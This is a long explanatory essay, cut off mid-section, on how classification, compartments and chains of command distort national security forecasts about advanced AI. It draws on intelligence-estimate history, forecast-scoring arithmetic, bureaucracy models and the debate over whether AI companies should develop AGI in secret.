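# How secrecy and hierarchy distort national security forecasts about advanced AI

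## What a national security forecast is and how one is made

A national security forecast is a judgment about the future that a defence ministry, an armed service or an intelligence agency prepares for the people who decide policy. These organisations forecast when a rival will have a new missile, whether a foreign government will fall and, in recent years, how fast artificial intelligence will improve and who will lead in it. Most of them are closed establishments, meaning that they restrict who may see the information behind a judgment and pass the judgment up through several ranks before a minister or president hears it.

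A closed national security establishment could be better or worse than an open group at judging where AI is going. It can draw on intercepted messages and agents' reports that nobody outside has, but it also keeps its analysts away from many people who could correct them, and those analysts know their superiors' opinions. Only a comparison of forecasts with outcomes can show whether closed establishments misjudge AI more, and if so, why. A fair comparison depends on knowing how analysts produce an estimate and what counts as getting one wrong.

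### From an agent's report to a president's desk

The best-documented example is the National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' formal joint judgment on a question. The National Intelligence Council, a small group of senior analysts, runs the process for the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies.

Much of the information available for a forecast is filtered before anyone starts to write. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, follow a single report from a human source. The case officer who hears it decides whether to pass it on. Reviewers at the agency decide what analysts will see, the analysts decide what to use, and their colleagues and superiors vet the resulting papers, a few of which contribute to an estimate. Some loss is unavoidable, but Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that it is uneven. Under the US Army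 manual they examine, a collector grades each report for the reliability of its source and for its content, and the content grade worsens when the report contradicts what analysts already believe. The reports that should change a forecast most are therefore marked down.

The estimate begins with a request, usually from a senior official, a military commander or the chair of a congressional committee. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *National Intelligence Estimates*, described the later steps as they stood in 2008. The National Intelligence Council writes terms of reference, a paper that sets the questions, the drafting assignments and the timetable. A lead drafter then writes the estimate. Experts in the agencies comment on the draft, their representatives debate it in a coordination meeting, and the clandestine service of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) checks the sources. Senior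 representatives of the agencies then approve the estimate at a board chaired by the Director. The process took less than three weeks for the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons and seventeen months for the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme.

Classification affects nearly every step. Beyond the ordinary levels of secrecy, officials keep some classified information in compartments, open only to people specifically admitted to them. A drafter with a high clearance may never learn that a relevant compartment exists. The services that gather the reports also do most of the checking of sources. For example, the clandestine service, the FBI and other collectors reviewed the sources for an estimate on terrorist threats to US territory that the Council began in October 2006, according to an account reposted by OODA Loop, a security news site. Most finished estimates stay classified, so outsiders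 cannot check their accuracy.

Rank affects a forecast from the moment a superior first vets an analyst's paper, and its effect is clearest at the final stage. Ford (1993), a former acting chairman of the Council, described the process in *Estimative Intelligence*. Working-level officers agreed on a text, and their principals then approved it, revised it or sent it back. The Council's own senior officers usually held the rank of general or admiral, or the civilian equivalent. A principal who disagreed could record a dissent, which is the process's main protection against forced agreement. Ford also noticed that the Council had a less obvious kind of power, because whatever text it brought to the meeting dominated the discussion. He called this the tyranny of the draft.

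Superiors sometimes correct their analysts. In 1962 the CIA's director, John McCone, rejected his analysts' advice about Cuba and pressed for the reconnaissance flights that found Soviet missiles there, according to the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*. To guard against pressure from above, the process also excludes policymakers from analysis and coordination, according to a CIA text on its safeguards written when the agency's director ran the system.

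Policymakers may not read the estimates they receive. Ford observed that the officials estimators most want to reach have the least time to read, and that they tend to prefer daily reporting to long-range judgment. In a Council report that became public in March 2026, analysts judged that even a large American assault would be unlikely to oust Iran's rulers. Tom Griffin notes in *Estimating the estimators*, an article in his newsletter on intelligence history, that the administration would not say whether President Trump had heard this judgment before he ordered the attack.

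By late 2026 this system was operating at reduced capacity. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director, dismissed the Council's acting chair and his deputy in May 2025, a week after the release of a memo from their agency that contradicted the administration's case for deporting Venezuelan migrants. Her office said that the two opposed the president, according to the Associated Press' *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (2025). About 20 more of the Council's staff had left or lost their posts by July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, reported that the CIA had stopped co-writing the Council's assessments, that output had slowed and that some analysts now avoided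 conclusions unwelcome to the White House. These accounts rest largely on unnamed officials, and the government disputes part of them. The CIA says it participates fully, and an official in the Director's office put output close to "historic trendlines". If the reports are right, the loss matters for accuracy, because agencies have to answer each other's objections when they write a joint estimate.

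### Three things to forecast and four ways to be wrong

A national security establishment may forecast the pace of AI, meaning when any system, whoever builds it, will be able to do some task. It may forecast a rival's position, such as how far Chinese developers trail American ones. Or it may forecast its own ability to use AI, such as how soon an air force can put a working system into its squadrons. These forecasts rest on different evidence, and the temptations to distort them also vary. A service might overrate its rival, underrate the technology and be too optimistic about its own plans in the same year.

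The National Intelligence Estimate suits only some questions about AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* explains that these estimates deal with foreign developments and do not directly compare American with foreign capabilities. So the question politicians most often ask about AI, who is ahead, falls partly outside the government's most careful forecasting process. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes the agencies' yearly public report, the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*. The 2026 edition lists AI beside quantum computing as a technological challenge, but concentrates on threats during the next year.

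A forecast on any of these subjects can be too high or too low. Abbot Smith, a CIA estimator, conceded around 1969 in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that American estimators had expected too many Soviet long-range missiles around 1961 and too few later in the decade. A forecast can also get the development right and the date wrong. In 1950 the estimators expected Soviet jet medium bombers in 1952, but the aircraft appeared in 1954. Forecasting a technology's pace too low is nearly the same mistake as forecasting it too late, but the two mistakes are different when the forecast is a count of missiles or chips at a fixed date.

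The remaining error is overconfidence, which means assigning probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent than the record justifies, whichever outcome they favor. An analyst who says "95 percent" about things that happen 70 percent of the time favors the right outcome on most of them but still misleads everyone who relies on the number.

### Scoring five forecasts by hand

Measuring overconfidence requires numerical odds, which estimators have rarely given. Friedman and Zeckhauser found any numerical odds in only 16 of 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994. Just over half of the estimates discussed a single possibility without explaining alternatives. Words are a poor substitute for numbers because people can use the same phrase to mean very different odds. In 1951 the CIA's estimators called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of their senior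 members, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Forecasts stated as numerical probabilities can be judged by their calibration and their Brier score. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events to which she gives a 70 percent probability occur. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

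Suppose two analysts answer the same five invented questions about a rival country's next year.

| Event | Outcome | Analyst A | A's squared gap | Analyst B | B's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its best public AI model matches the world leader's | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Its air force puts AI-piloted jets into a combat unit | No | 70% | 0.49 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| Its largest AI data centre doubles in capacity | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 95% | 0.0025 |
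| It bans exports of AI software | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| It opens a state institute for AI testing | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.148** | | **0.1825** |

Both analysts lean the right way on four questions out of five, so they tie on a simple count of hits. The Brier score separates them because B gains a little on each success but loses heavily on the one failure.

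Counting hits also gives analysts an incentive to overstate their certainty. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine an analyst in 2012 who thinks it 60 percent likely that Syria's president will keep power through the year. If her scorer counts hits, she does best to predict that he will stay, for an expected score of 0.6. If the scorer instead awards points equal to the probability she gave to whatever happens, an honest 60–40 forecast has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so she still does better to feign certainty. The Brier score, on which lower is better, removes this incentive. Her honest forecast has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, against 0.40 if she feigns certainty.

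A forecaster's score still depends on how hard the questions are. Smith guessed that most judgments in the estimates were correct, but he saw no reason for pride because most were easy. A fair comparison of closed and open forecasters therefore has to put the same questions to both at the same time. Many forecasts can't be scored because the situation they describe never happens, as when estimators predict how a country will respond to an American move that the United States never makes.

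People nonetheless judge forecasters by their worst miss. Smith wrote that estimators used "probable" to mean odds of about 60 or 65 percent, so probable events should fail to happen more than a third of the time, yet senior readers treated each failure as a plain error. A forecaster whose "90 percent" events happen nine times in ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one miss in ten independent forecasts at that level. An overconfident colleague whose "90 percent" events happen only three times in four still has about a one-in-four chance of getting nine or ten right. It is therefore hard to tell the two apart from one failure, or even from ten forecasts. Forecasters of AI are even harder to judge, because one surprise in the technology can make many of their forecasts wrong at once.

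### Why AI is an unusual subject

The estimating process developed around weapons that states built. The Soviet government tested its missiles where American radar could follow them and put them in silos that satellites could photograph. But private companies build most of the leading AI systems. A company may release a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems in existence, or keep it internal, sometimes permanently. An analyst who studies only released products therefore has an outdated picture of what the most capable systems can do.

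This upsets the usual division between insiders and outsiders. A US agency trying to judge the pace of AI may lack facts held by a company in California, and it has narrower legal powers to collect them at home than abroad. Much useful evidence is public, including research papers, test results and models that anyone can download, so secret collection may add less than it did for missiles. But the companies also guard their results, and their staff answer to bosses too. The natural comparison for the establishment's forecasts is with those of independent researchers, professional forecasters and company insiders, who have very different access to information.

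Estimates can also take too long to keep up with AI. The Iran estimate took seventeen months, and a leading company can release several new models in that time. A carefully debated estimate may therefore describe systems that nobody uses any more.

### Secrecy, hierarchy and ordinary difficulty

A closed forecast about AI can turn out wrong for three broad reasons, each of which calls for a different test. If the subject was simply hard, outsiders who faced the same question at the same time should have done about as badly. If secrecy caused the error, it should trace back to evidence the forecasters could not see or to critics who could not see the forecast, and people with wider access should have done better. If hierarchy caused the error, someone at a lower rank should have held a better judgment that changed or lost its emphasis on the way up. Early drafts, dissents and analysts' private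 forecasts may show this.

The 2002 Iraq estimate, in which the agencies wrongly judged that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, shows signs of all three. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the agencies had no human sources in Iraq reporting on such weapons after UN inspectors left in 1998, which would have hampered any forecaster. Critics also found that the agencies shared information poorly. State Department analysts doubted the nuclear judgment, but Friedman and Zeckhauser count 42 paragraphs supporting the majority view in the opening section and a two-paragraph box of objections at its end. A Senate committee put most weight on the fact that analysts, collectors and managers had all assumed the weapons existed and read ambiguous evidence accordingly. Secrecy and rank can protect such an assumption from challenge, but open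 groups share assumptions too. Blaming the closed system for the error therefore requires showing that outsiders with the same thin evidence would have judged better.

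## How secrecy cuts off information and criticism

Outsiders can forecast better than a closed establishment, even if they are no cleverer, because there are more of them and they do not all read the same reports. An agency loses that advantage when it restricts who may see its evidence. These restrictions also keep related facts apart and hide mistakes that forecasters could learn from. Some experiments suggest that people trust a document more because it is secret. Secrecy does have real benefits for agencies, above all protecting their sources. Professional AI forecasters now disagree about whether the same tradeoff makes sense for AI companies.

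### Fewer people can check a judgment

Suppose that n judges each estimate the year in which a rival country will build a certain AI system, and that an official averages their answers. Over many questions each judge's errors average zero, with variance s², the average squared error. Let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when everyone makes the same mistake. The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Its variance is therefore the sum of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², all divided by n². This simplifies to:

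error variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding judges shrinks only the part of the error that they do not share.

| Number of judges | Weakly related errors (r = 0.2) | Strongly related errors (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 s² | 1.00 s² |
| 3 | 0.47 s² | 0.73 s² |
| 30 | 0.23 s² | 0.61 s² |
| Unlimited | 0.20 s² | 0.60 s² |

Going from 3 judges to 30 halves the variance when the correlation between judges is 0.2, but cuts it by only about a sixth when the correlation is 0.6. No number of judges with a correlation of 0.6 can get the variance as low as three judges with a correlation of 0.2.

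Analysts in a closed establishment are probably closer to the right-hand column, because they read the same intercepts, learn the same methods and comment on the same draft. They also read more narrowly than they need to. National Intelligence University (2023), the US agencies' own college, describes a strong preference for classified over open sources, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. If an agency clears twenty more people but shows them the same material, it gets more agreement but not much more accuracy.

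Secret evidence could still make each judge more accurate, which lowers s². Under the formula, three cleared judges at r = 0.6 do as well as thirty outsiders at r = 0.2 only if the insiders' s² is 31 percent of the outsiders', which makes a typical insider's error about 56 percent as large. An advantage that large is plausible for estimates of the range of a missile whose test flights the agency has tracked. It is less plausible for forecasts of the pace of AI, where secret collection probably adds less.

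Extra people are useful for more than averaging. A single critic can spot a bad assumption, so a small group may be enough for this purpose. In *Better Together*, 15 independent raters scored the reasoning in 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a checklist based on the official US standards for analysis. Individual raters' scores were unreliable even after training, but the combined scores were reliable. The paper recommends using at least three raters, which any agency can find.

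But reviewers help little when they share the author's assumption, as they did when assessing Iraq's weapons in 2002. The formula understates the damage from such a mistake because it assumes that errors average zero. A bias that everyone shares adds its full square to the average squared error, no matter how many people an agency consults.

### Compartments keep related facts apart

Averaging forecasts combines people's answers but not the facts behind them. Suppose a rival state may be building a very large secret AI data centre, and everyone starts by thinking this 10 percent likely. An analyst in one compartment sees satellite pictures of new power lines, someone in a second reads an intercepted order for cooling equipment, and an agent tells a third that several senior researchers have left their university. The clues are independent, and each is three times as likely if the data centre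 exists as if it does not.

The starting odds are 1 to 9. One clue raises them to 3 to 9, or 25 percent, and all three raise them to 27 to 9, or 75 percent. If the analysts cannot share their evidence with each other, each reports 25 percent. A director who averages the reports also arrives at 25 percent, although the agency's combined evidence supports 75 percent.

Compartments can also make a forecast too high. Suppose that two of these reports came from the same informant by different routes, but nobody knows this because the informant's identity is in a separate compartment. A director who treats the reports as independent multiplies the odds by nine and reaches 50 percent, when the single clue justifies only 25 percent. Similar double counting happens when published material is presented as secret. In the 1950s, according to a CIA article on open sources, European con men reportedly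 passed off Soviet newspaper articles as intelligence to the CIA and the Gehlen Organization, a West German spy service. An analyst who had also read the newspapers would have counted the same story twice.

A director with full access could avoid both errors only by knowing which compartments to ask about. The restrictions also affect whether analysts use secret material. Parsons, in *The Utility of Secret Intelligence in Secret-Intelligence Resistant Political and Bureaucratic Cultures*, observes that policy analysts who write papers with secret material cannot show them to managers without a clearance, who may be the people able to advance their careers. An ambitious analyst therefore has a reason to leave the secrets out even when they would improve the forecast.

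Nobody outside the agencies can say how often these things happen. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) notes that accurate studies of decisions in security organisations are rare because sharing is restricted. The data-centre example shows that compartments can change a forecast substantially, but not that they usually do.

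### Hidden errors slow down learning

A weather forecaster knows by the next evening whether it rained, but an analyst who forecasts a rival's AI programme may wait years to learn whether she was right. By then she may have changed jobs, and if her forecast is in a restricted compartment, her successor may be unable to look it up.

Ten forecasts made at 90 percent confidence are too few to distinguish an analyst who is right 90 percent of the time from one who is right 75 percent of the time, but a hundred are enough. If a reviewer accepts anyone with at least 84 correct forecasts out of 100 as well calibrated, she misjudges each of these two analysts only about 2 percent of the time. Few analysts make a hundred forecasts at one level of confidence within a few years, so an agency has to pool the records of many people. Anyone can pool published forecasts, but pooling classified ones requires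 a reviewer who has all the right clearances and permission to report bad news.

Agencies can also use a method for a long time without a proper test of whether it works. They advise their analysts to use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which the analyst sets out several explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, pointed out that nobody had rigorously tested such methods. They compared analysts who had just learned the technique and used it with others from the same cohort who had not. An evaluation of structured methods by Karvetski and others, summarised by van Gerwen and colleagues, found them ineffective and in some respects harmful to probability judgments. Secrecy doesn't fully explain the delay, because professions that work in the open also adopt untested methods,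 but outside researchers might have run the test sooner if they had been able to see the forecasts.

Secrecy also protects the people who made the mistake, because the organisation behind a bad estimate often has a say in when outsiders may read it. In 1997, the US Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. The commission accepted that some secrecy saves lives, but argued that too much leaves policymakers badly informed and the government unaccountable.

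The commission wanted a law under which information would normally stay classified for no more than ten years unless the agency justified an extension. That would greatly help historians but do little for AI forecasting. Under that rule, the public could now read the AI forecasts of 2016, which predate the design behind today's language models.

### Trusting a document because it is secret

Travers, Van Boven and Judd proposed in *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014) that people use secrecy as a rule of thumb for quality. In the first of their three experiments, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

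The second experiment used two real policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. The papers took opposite sides on whether the United States should try to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers told participants that one paper had been classified and the other had always been public, choosing at random which was which. Each paper was "secret" for some readers and "public" for others, so a difference in quality between the papers could not explain the result. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey 2013) reports that, on a scale from 1 to 11, secret papers averaged 7.46 for quality and public ones 6.93. The difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but it is only about a twentieth of the scale.

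In the third experiment, participants read a single memo that National Security Council staff wrote in 1978 about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Some learned that it had been secret, and others that it had always been public. Those who thought it had been secret rated it more accurate and useful. They also judged the council's decisions wiser, as Van Boven and Judd explained in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*. Richey reports a correlation of 0.41 between ratings of information and ratings of decisions, with a p-value of 0.003. If this is a simple correlation, the two figures imply a sample of about 50 people. The result suggests that a leader who refers to secret evidence may win extra trust for both the evidence and the decision.

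Later tests on people with intelligence training gave mixed results. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe an experiment by Pedersen and Jansen that gave invented scenarios to intelligence students and professionals. Participants gave more weight to secret than to open-source information, but the effect disappeared when the problems were simpler. In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (2023), Mandel, Irwin and colleagues found no such effect among professional analysts who saw only the standard grades for a source's reliability and a report's credibility. Their samples were small.

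The label may matter most when people have nothing better to go on. When a problem is simple, they can judge the content themselves, and a grade gives them directly what they would otherwise have to infer from the label. Predicting when a rival will reach some level of AI is complex, so the label could matter a good deal there, although none of these experiments tested technology forecasts.

Dick Heuer objected in the comments under Richey's article that a preference for secret information is a bias only if that information is no more accurate. He has a point, because if secret reports are right more often, readers should take the label into account. But agencies also stamp ordinary material secret, which doesn't make it more accurate. If true secrets are right 80 percent of the time, ordinary reports are right 60 percent of the time, and half of the stamped reports are ordinary, then stamped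 reports are right only 70 percent of the time. A reader who expects them to be right 80 percent of the time is overconfident by ten points. According to the same CIA article, James Lilley, a CIA case officer, learned early in his career that Chinese agents had sold his office embroidered versions of provincial newspaper articles.

### What secrecy protects

Defenders of secrecy can also argue that it makes forecasts more accurate. If an agency publishes a forecast along with its evidence, the rival may find the agent or change its codes, and next year's forecast will be worse. In a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) article, the scholar Jennifer Sims makes a similar point about intelligence from public sources. She argues that its value lies in the edge it gives, and "edges disappear if you give them away", though she also wants democracies to move everything that does not need secrecy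 out of the intelligence agencies. According to Stanley Center (2022), the agencies can also bring deeper experience to a question than outsiders are likely to have.

However, agencies can sometimes publish a conclusion without exposing its source. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American and British agencies published blunt assessments of Russian intentions and details of suspected plots to create a pretext for war (Rovner, 2022, *Intelligence and War*). Anyone could compare those warnings with what happened. The governments had an unusually strong reason to publish, because they hoped to rally support against the attack. They will often have no such reason to publish a forecast about AI.

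The other main argument for secrecy is that it encourages candour. Rovner (2020), in *The Blessings of Secrecy*, argues that advisers are more willing to tell leaders unwelcome things in private, and that leaders accept bad news more readily when it cannot hurt them politically. Once the public expects to read estimates, leaders have a reason to pressure analysts, and analysts with strong views have a reason to slant their findings. In 2019 the intelligence chiefs publicly contradicted President Trump on Russia, Iran, North Korea and the Islamic State, and he tweeted that perhaps they should go back to school. By early 2020 officials were reportedly trying to drop the public part of the annual threat briefing.

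Gabbard's dismissal of the National Intelligence Council's two leaders in 2025 fits Rovner's account, since the memo made public a week earlier might have harmed them less if it had stayed secret.

The argument that secrecy encourages candour works only if advisers mainly fear the public. Those who fear their own superiors may be more exposed in private, where nobody else can see the pressure on them. Officials can also use the candour argument to avoid scrutiny. The UK government refused the Iraq Inquiry's request to disclose Cabinet minutes on military action in Iraq, saying that effective Cabinet government depended on secrecy, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026). Published minutes could have shown whether secrecy had made ministers candid.

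Candour also requires less secrecy than the agencies practise. An adviser who fears headlines is safe if the estimate stays secret until the leader has left office, and she loses little if analysts in the next building can read it now. The argument therefore supports withholding estimates from the public for some years, but gives much weaker support to compartments or to hiding errors indefinitely. Rovner himself opposed ending the public briefing. He also thinks greater openness has probably improved intelligence by bringing in people with more varied experience. Such recruits lower r in the averaging formula.

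### Should companies develop AGI in secret?

AI companies now face a similar choice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that American AI laboratories were in effect handing their secrets to the Chinese government. He thought there was a real possibility that companies would build AGI, roughly AI that can do the work of an AI researcher, within three or four years. He wanted to protect both the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a finished model, and the methods for building it. He estimated that stolen methods could be worth as much to China as ten times more computing power.

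Aschenbrenner thinks that only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, so the company could vet them, monitor them and keep the details from everyone else. For later systems he wants data centres with no outside connection, researchers working in the kind of secure rooms that intelligence agencies use, and strict limits on who can see what information, all with government help. He answers the objection that this would slow American research by arguing that 90 percent of the speed with a protected lead is better than a lead that rivals can steal. He also argues that a lead of a year or two, unlike one of a month or two, would leave time to make the systems safe.

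Aschenbrenner does not discuss how his secrecy rules would affect forecasts, but the effects would be large. Officials would probably learn much more about the most capable systems, because the government would be helping to guard them, while everyone else would learn less. His own forecast rests on trends that outsiders can estimate, such as a roughly threefold yearly gain in how efficiently AI developers use computing power. He notes that the leading laboratories have already stopped publishing their advances. Under his rules, outsiders would find it much harder to repeat his calculation or find a mistake in it. Officials might also have incomplete information, since people who each know one breakthrough are in the same position as the analysts who each had one clue.

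His own essay also forecast that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but outsiders cannot tell whether the forecast was right, because spies keep successful thefts secret and the victims may never notice them.

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI, makes the opposing case in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. The essay uses a more demanding definition of AGI, an AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. It predicts that companies will keep such a system secret for months while they use it to build better ones. Only a few dozen people would check whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outside experts, because each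 one might leak. The essay compares this with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, whose leaders kept it secret from Congress but failed to stop Soviet spies from learning about it.

The author guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. If that delay is steady, forecasters who see only public systems date each advance late but still get the rate of progress right. If the delay grows, they underestimate the rate too. For example, if it rose from three months to nine over two years, they would see only 18 months' worth of progress in 24 months and underestimate the pace by a quarter. This would happen just as the companies were relying more on AI to do their research.

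The same author used to think openness was dangerous because it would make rivals race harder. He now believes they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out what is happening even if the American public does not. He would still keep the weights from terrorists. But once a company's AI passed some agreed level, he would have the company publish its best internal results and its argument for why its systems are safe. He would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models the company uses internally. He accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner.

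The two proposals conflict less over forecasting than their titles suggest. Aschenbrenner mainly wants to hide weights and methods, while forecasters mostly need to know what the systems can do, when they first could do it and how much computing power they took. A company could publish much of that without revealing its weights or methods. The main disagreement is over how much a rival gains from knowing that something is possible, which neither author measures.

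The quality of outside checking would also depend on what the ten thousand researchers could see. If they could run their own tests on the models, their errors would differ and their combined judgment would improve. If they could only read the company's own safety document, the correlation between their errors (r) would stay high, and at r = 0.6 ten thousand of them would do barely better than thirty.

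## How rank filters what reaches decision-makers

Even when analysts have all the evidence, their forecast usually changes on its way up to a minister or president. Much of the change is ordinary summary, which a busy leader needs. Some of it comes from people who slant a judgment because they want something from the person above them, and a leader who sees only the final version may be unable to tell the difference.

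### What each layer removes

The economist Gordon Tullock described how hierarchies lose information in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs took up the idea in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). If each of n layers passes on a share f of what it receives, the share that reaches the top is fⁿ. With six layers, 53 percent reaches the top if each passes on 90 percent, and under 2 percent if each passes on half. An American intelligence judgment can easily pass through six layers: the analyst's superiors, the lead drafter, the agencies' representatives, the senior board, the Director and the staff who brief the president.

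Losing 98 percent of the content does no harm if the layers keep the right 2 percent. An article on Mises Wire, a libertarian site, describes this as the official theory of hierarchy: each manager picks out the most important information from below, until the president gets a two-page memo distilled from the work of a vast number of people. Tullock objected that the theory leaves out whether each official has a reason to pass on the best information. An Econlib article on his work explains that government offices have no profits by which to judge their staff, so supervisors fall back on criteria like flattery, seniority and popularity.

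The same arithmetic applies when reviewers shade a forecast. Suppose analysts think that a rival will match the best American AI model in 24 months, while the president is known to think it will take 6. If each of six layers moves the forecast it receives a tenth of the way towards the president's view, 53 percent of the 18-month gap remains, and he hears "about 16 months". Each reviewer has moved the date by less than two months and could honestly call the change a matter of emphasis.

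The model leaves out several things that make real hierarchies work better. Leaders can call an analyst, read a raw report, or use two chains of command. If each chain delivers 53 percent of the information and the losses are independent, together they deliver 78 percent, although a second chain adds little if officials in both cut the same unwelcome parts. Staff who know how the layers shade a forecast can reverse it. In the example, an aide who knew the rate could turn 16 months back into 24, but only if the layers shaded every forecast in the same way. Reviewers may also catch a mistake or add a fact that the analyst did not know.

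### Vague advisers and agreeable ones

The layer model treats the loss of information as mechanical. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled an adviser who chooses his words to influence a superior who knows he is doing so. They found that his messages become vaguer as his interests move further from hers.

Suppose a rival will put AI-piloted jets into service within the next 60 months, and an air force chief thinks every date in that period is equally likely. Her analyst knows the true date, but she can't check what he tells her. She will plan for the average of the dates his message leaves possible. He thinks she always prepares too slowly, so he wants her to plan for a date three months earlier than the true one.

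The subordinate wants his superior to plan for a date three months earlier than the true one, so he cannot credibly report an exact date. If she believed his reports, he would subtract three months from each. She would expect that and add three back, so he would subtract six, and so on. But she can believe broad ranges. The most informative set has three: "within 32 months", "32 to 52 months" and "52 to 60 months". If the true date is month 32, he wants her to plan for month 29. "Within 32 months" would make her plan for month 16, and "32 to 52 months" for month 42. Both are 13 months from month 29, so he gains nothing by choosing one over the other. If the true date is earlier, he prefers the earlier range, and if it is later, he prefers the later one, so he reports the true range.

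| How much earlier the analyst wants her to plan | The most he can credibly convey | Her typical error |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | The exact date | 0 months |
| 3 months | 0–32, 32–52 or 52–60 months | 7.6 months |
| 6 months | 0–42 or 42–60 months | 10.5 months |
| 15 months or more | Nothing | 17.3 months |

A disagreement of only three months leaves the decision-maker with a typical error more than twice as large, where the typical error is the square root of the average squared error. The analyst is also vaguest about near dates, which she most needs to know.

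However, the chief's plans are not too early on average, because she knows which way the analyst leans and allows for it. A slant that everyone knows about makes forecasts less precise but doesn't bias them. They become biased only if she misjudges the slant, which is easier to do if she has never met the analyst and his judgment reaches her through several other people. Real analysts also have reputations to protect, and colleagues can ask to see their evidence. These checks are weaker for a forecast about AI that nobody can grade for five years.

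Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) models a subordinate who has no stake in the decision and only wants a good evaluation. His superior doesn't know the truth either, so she judges his work by comparing it with her own information. If he has no idea what she thinks, his best guess at her view is his own honest finding, and he reports it. If he has some idea of her opinion, he does better to shift his report towards it. For example, if an analyst's evidence shows a rival trailing by 12 months, but he has heard that his chief believes the gap is 4, he will report something in between. The surer he is of her opinion, the closer his answer will be to 4. Prendergast found that stronger rewards for good work also strengthen the incentive to conform, so an organisation that wants honest reports may have to reward performance less.

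A chief who doesn't notice when her analysts are repeating her view becomes overconfident. Suppose she starts at even odds that a rival has a secret AI programme, then finds evidence that is three times as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't, which takes her to 75 percent. Three analysts then agree with her. If each had independently found equally strong evidence, she should be about 99 percent sure, but if they were only repeating her view, she should still be at 75 percent.

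### What a missed threat costs

Blame can distort a forecast even when the analyst and his superior want the same thing. Suppose an analyst gets nine units of blame for missing a threat and one for a false alarm. If the threat has probability p, he can expect 9p units of blame for staying silent and 1 − p for warning. Warning brings less blame whenever 9p is greater than 1 − p, which means at any probability above 10 percent. If he thinks a threat is 20 percent likely, he expects 1.8 units for silence and 0.8 for a warning, so he warns, although four out of five such warnings will be false.

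In *The Future of Intelligence*, a collection of essays by Immerman, Betts and colleagues (2023), Genevieve Lester of the US Army War College writes that when something goes wrong, the main responsibility has historically fallen on intelligence agencies rather than the officials they serve. She thinks this is changing as officials get intelligence faster and act on it at once.

An analyst whose career would suffer nine times as much from a missed threat as from a false alarm has reason to warn when the probability of a threat reaches 10 percent. That threshold is sensible if a missed threat also does the country nine times as much harm as a false alarm. If it does only three times as much harm, the right threshold is 25 percent, and the analyst will warn too often. Stating the probability would solve much of the problem, because readers could then apply their own threshold.

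The same incentives can silence an analyst. Suppose an air force analyst believes that cheap AI-controlled drones will make his service's planned fighter obsolete. His superiors will resent the warning whether or not it is right, so he loses another five units by giving it. He now warns only if 9p is greater than 5 + (1 − p), which means he must be more than 60 percent sure. If he would lose nine units or more from their resentment, he stays silent even when he is certain. But if he is warning about a rival's AI and the warning supports a budget request, his superiors may reward him by half a unit, which lowers his threshold to 5 percent.

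These penalties are hypothetical, but they show how one honest analyst could make a service too worried about its rival and too relaxed about its own plans. Analysts also face less blame when everyone misses the same thing, which makes silence even safer.

### Two versions of a cable from Saigon

American reporting from Vietnam in 1964 and 1965 included both muted forecasts and early warnings. The fullest account of the cables is in an official history of John McCone's time as CIA director, which the agency released with parts blacked out (CIA, 2015).

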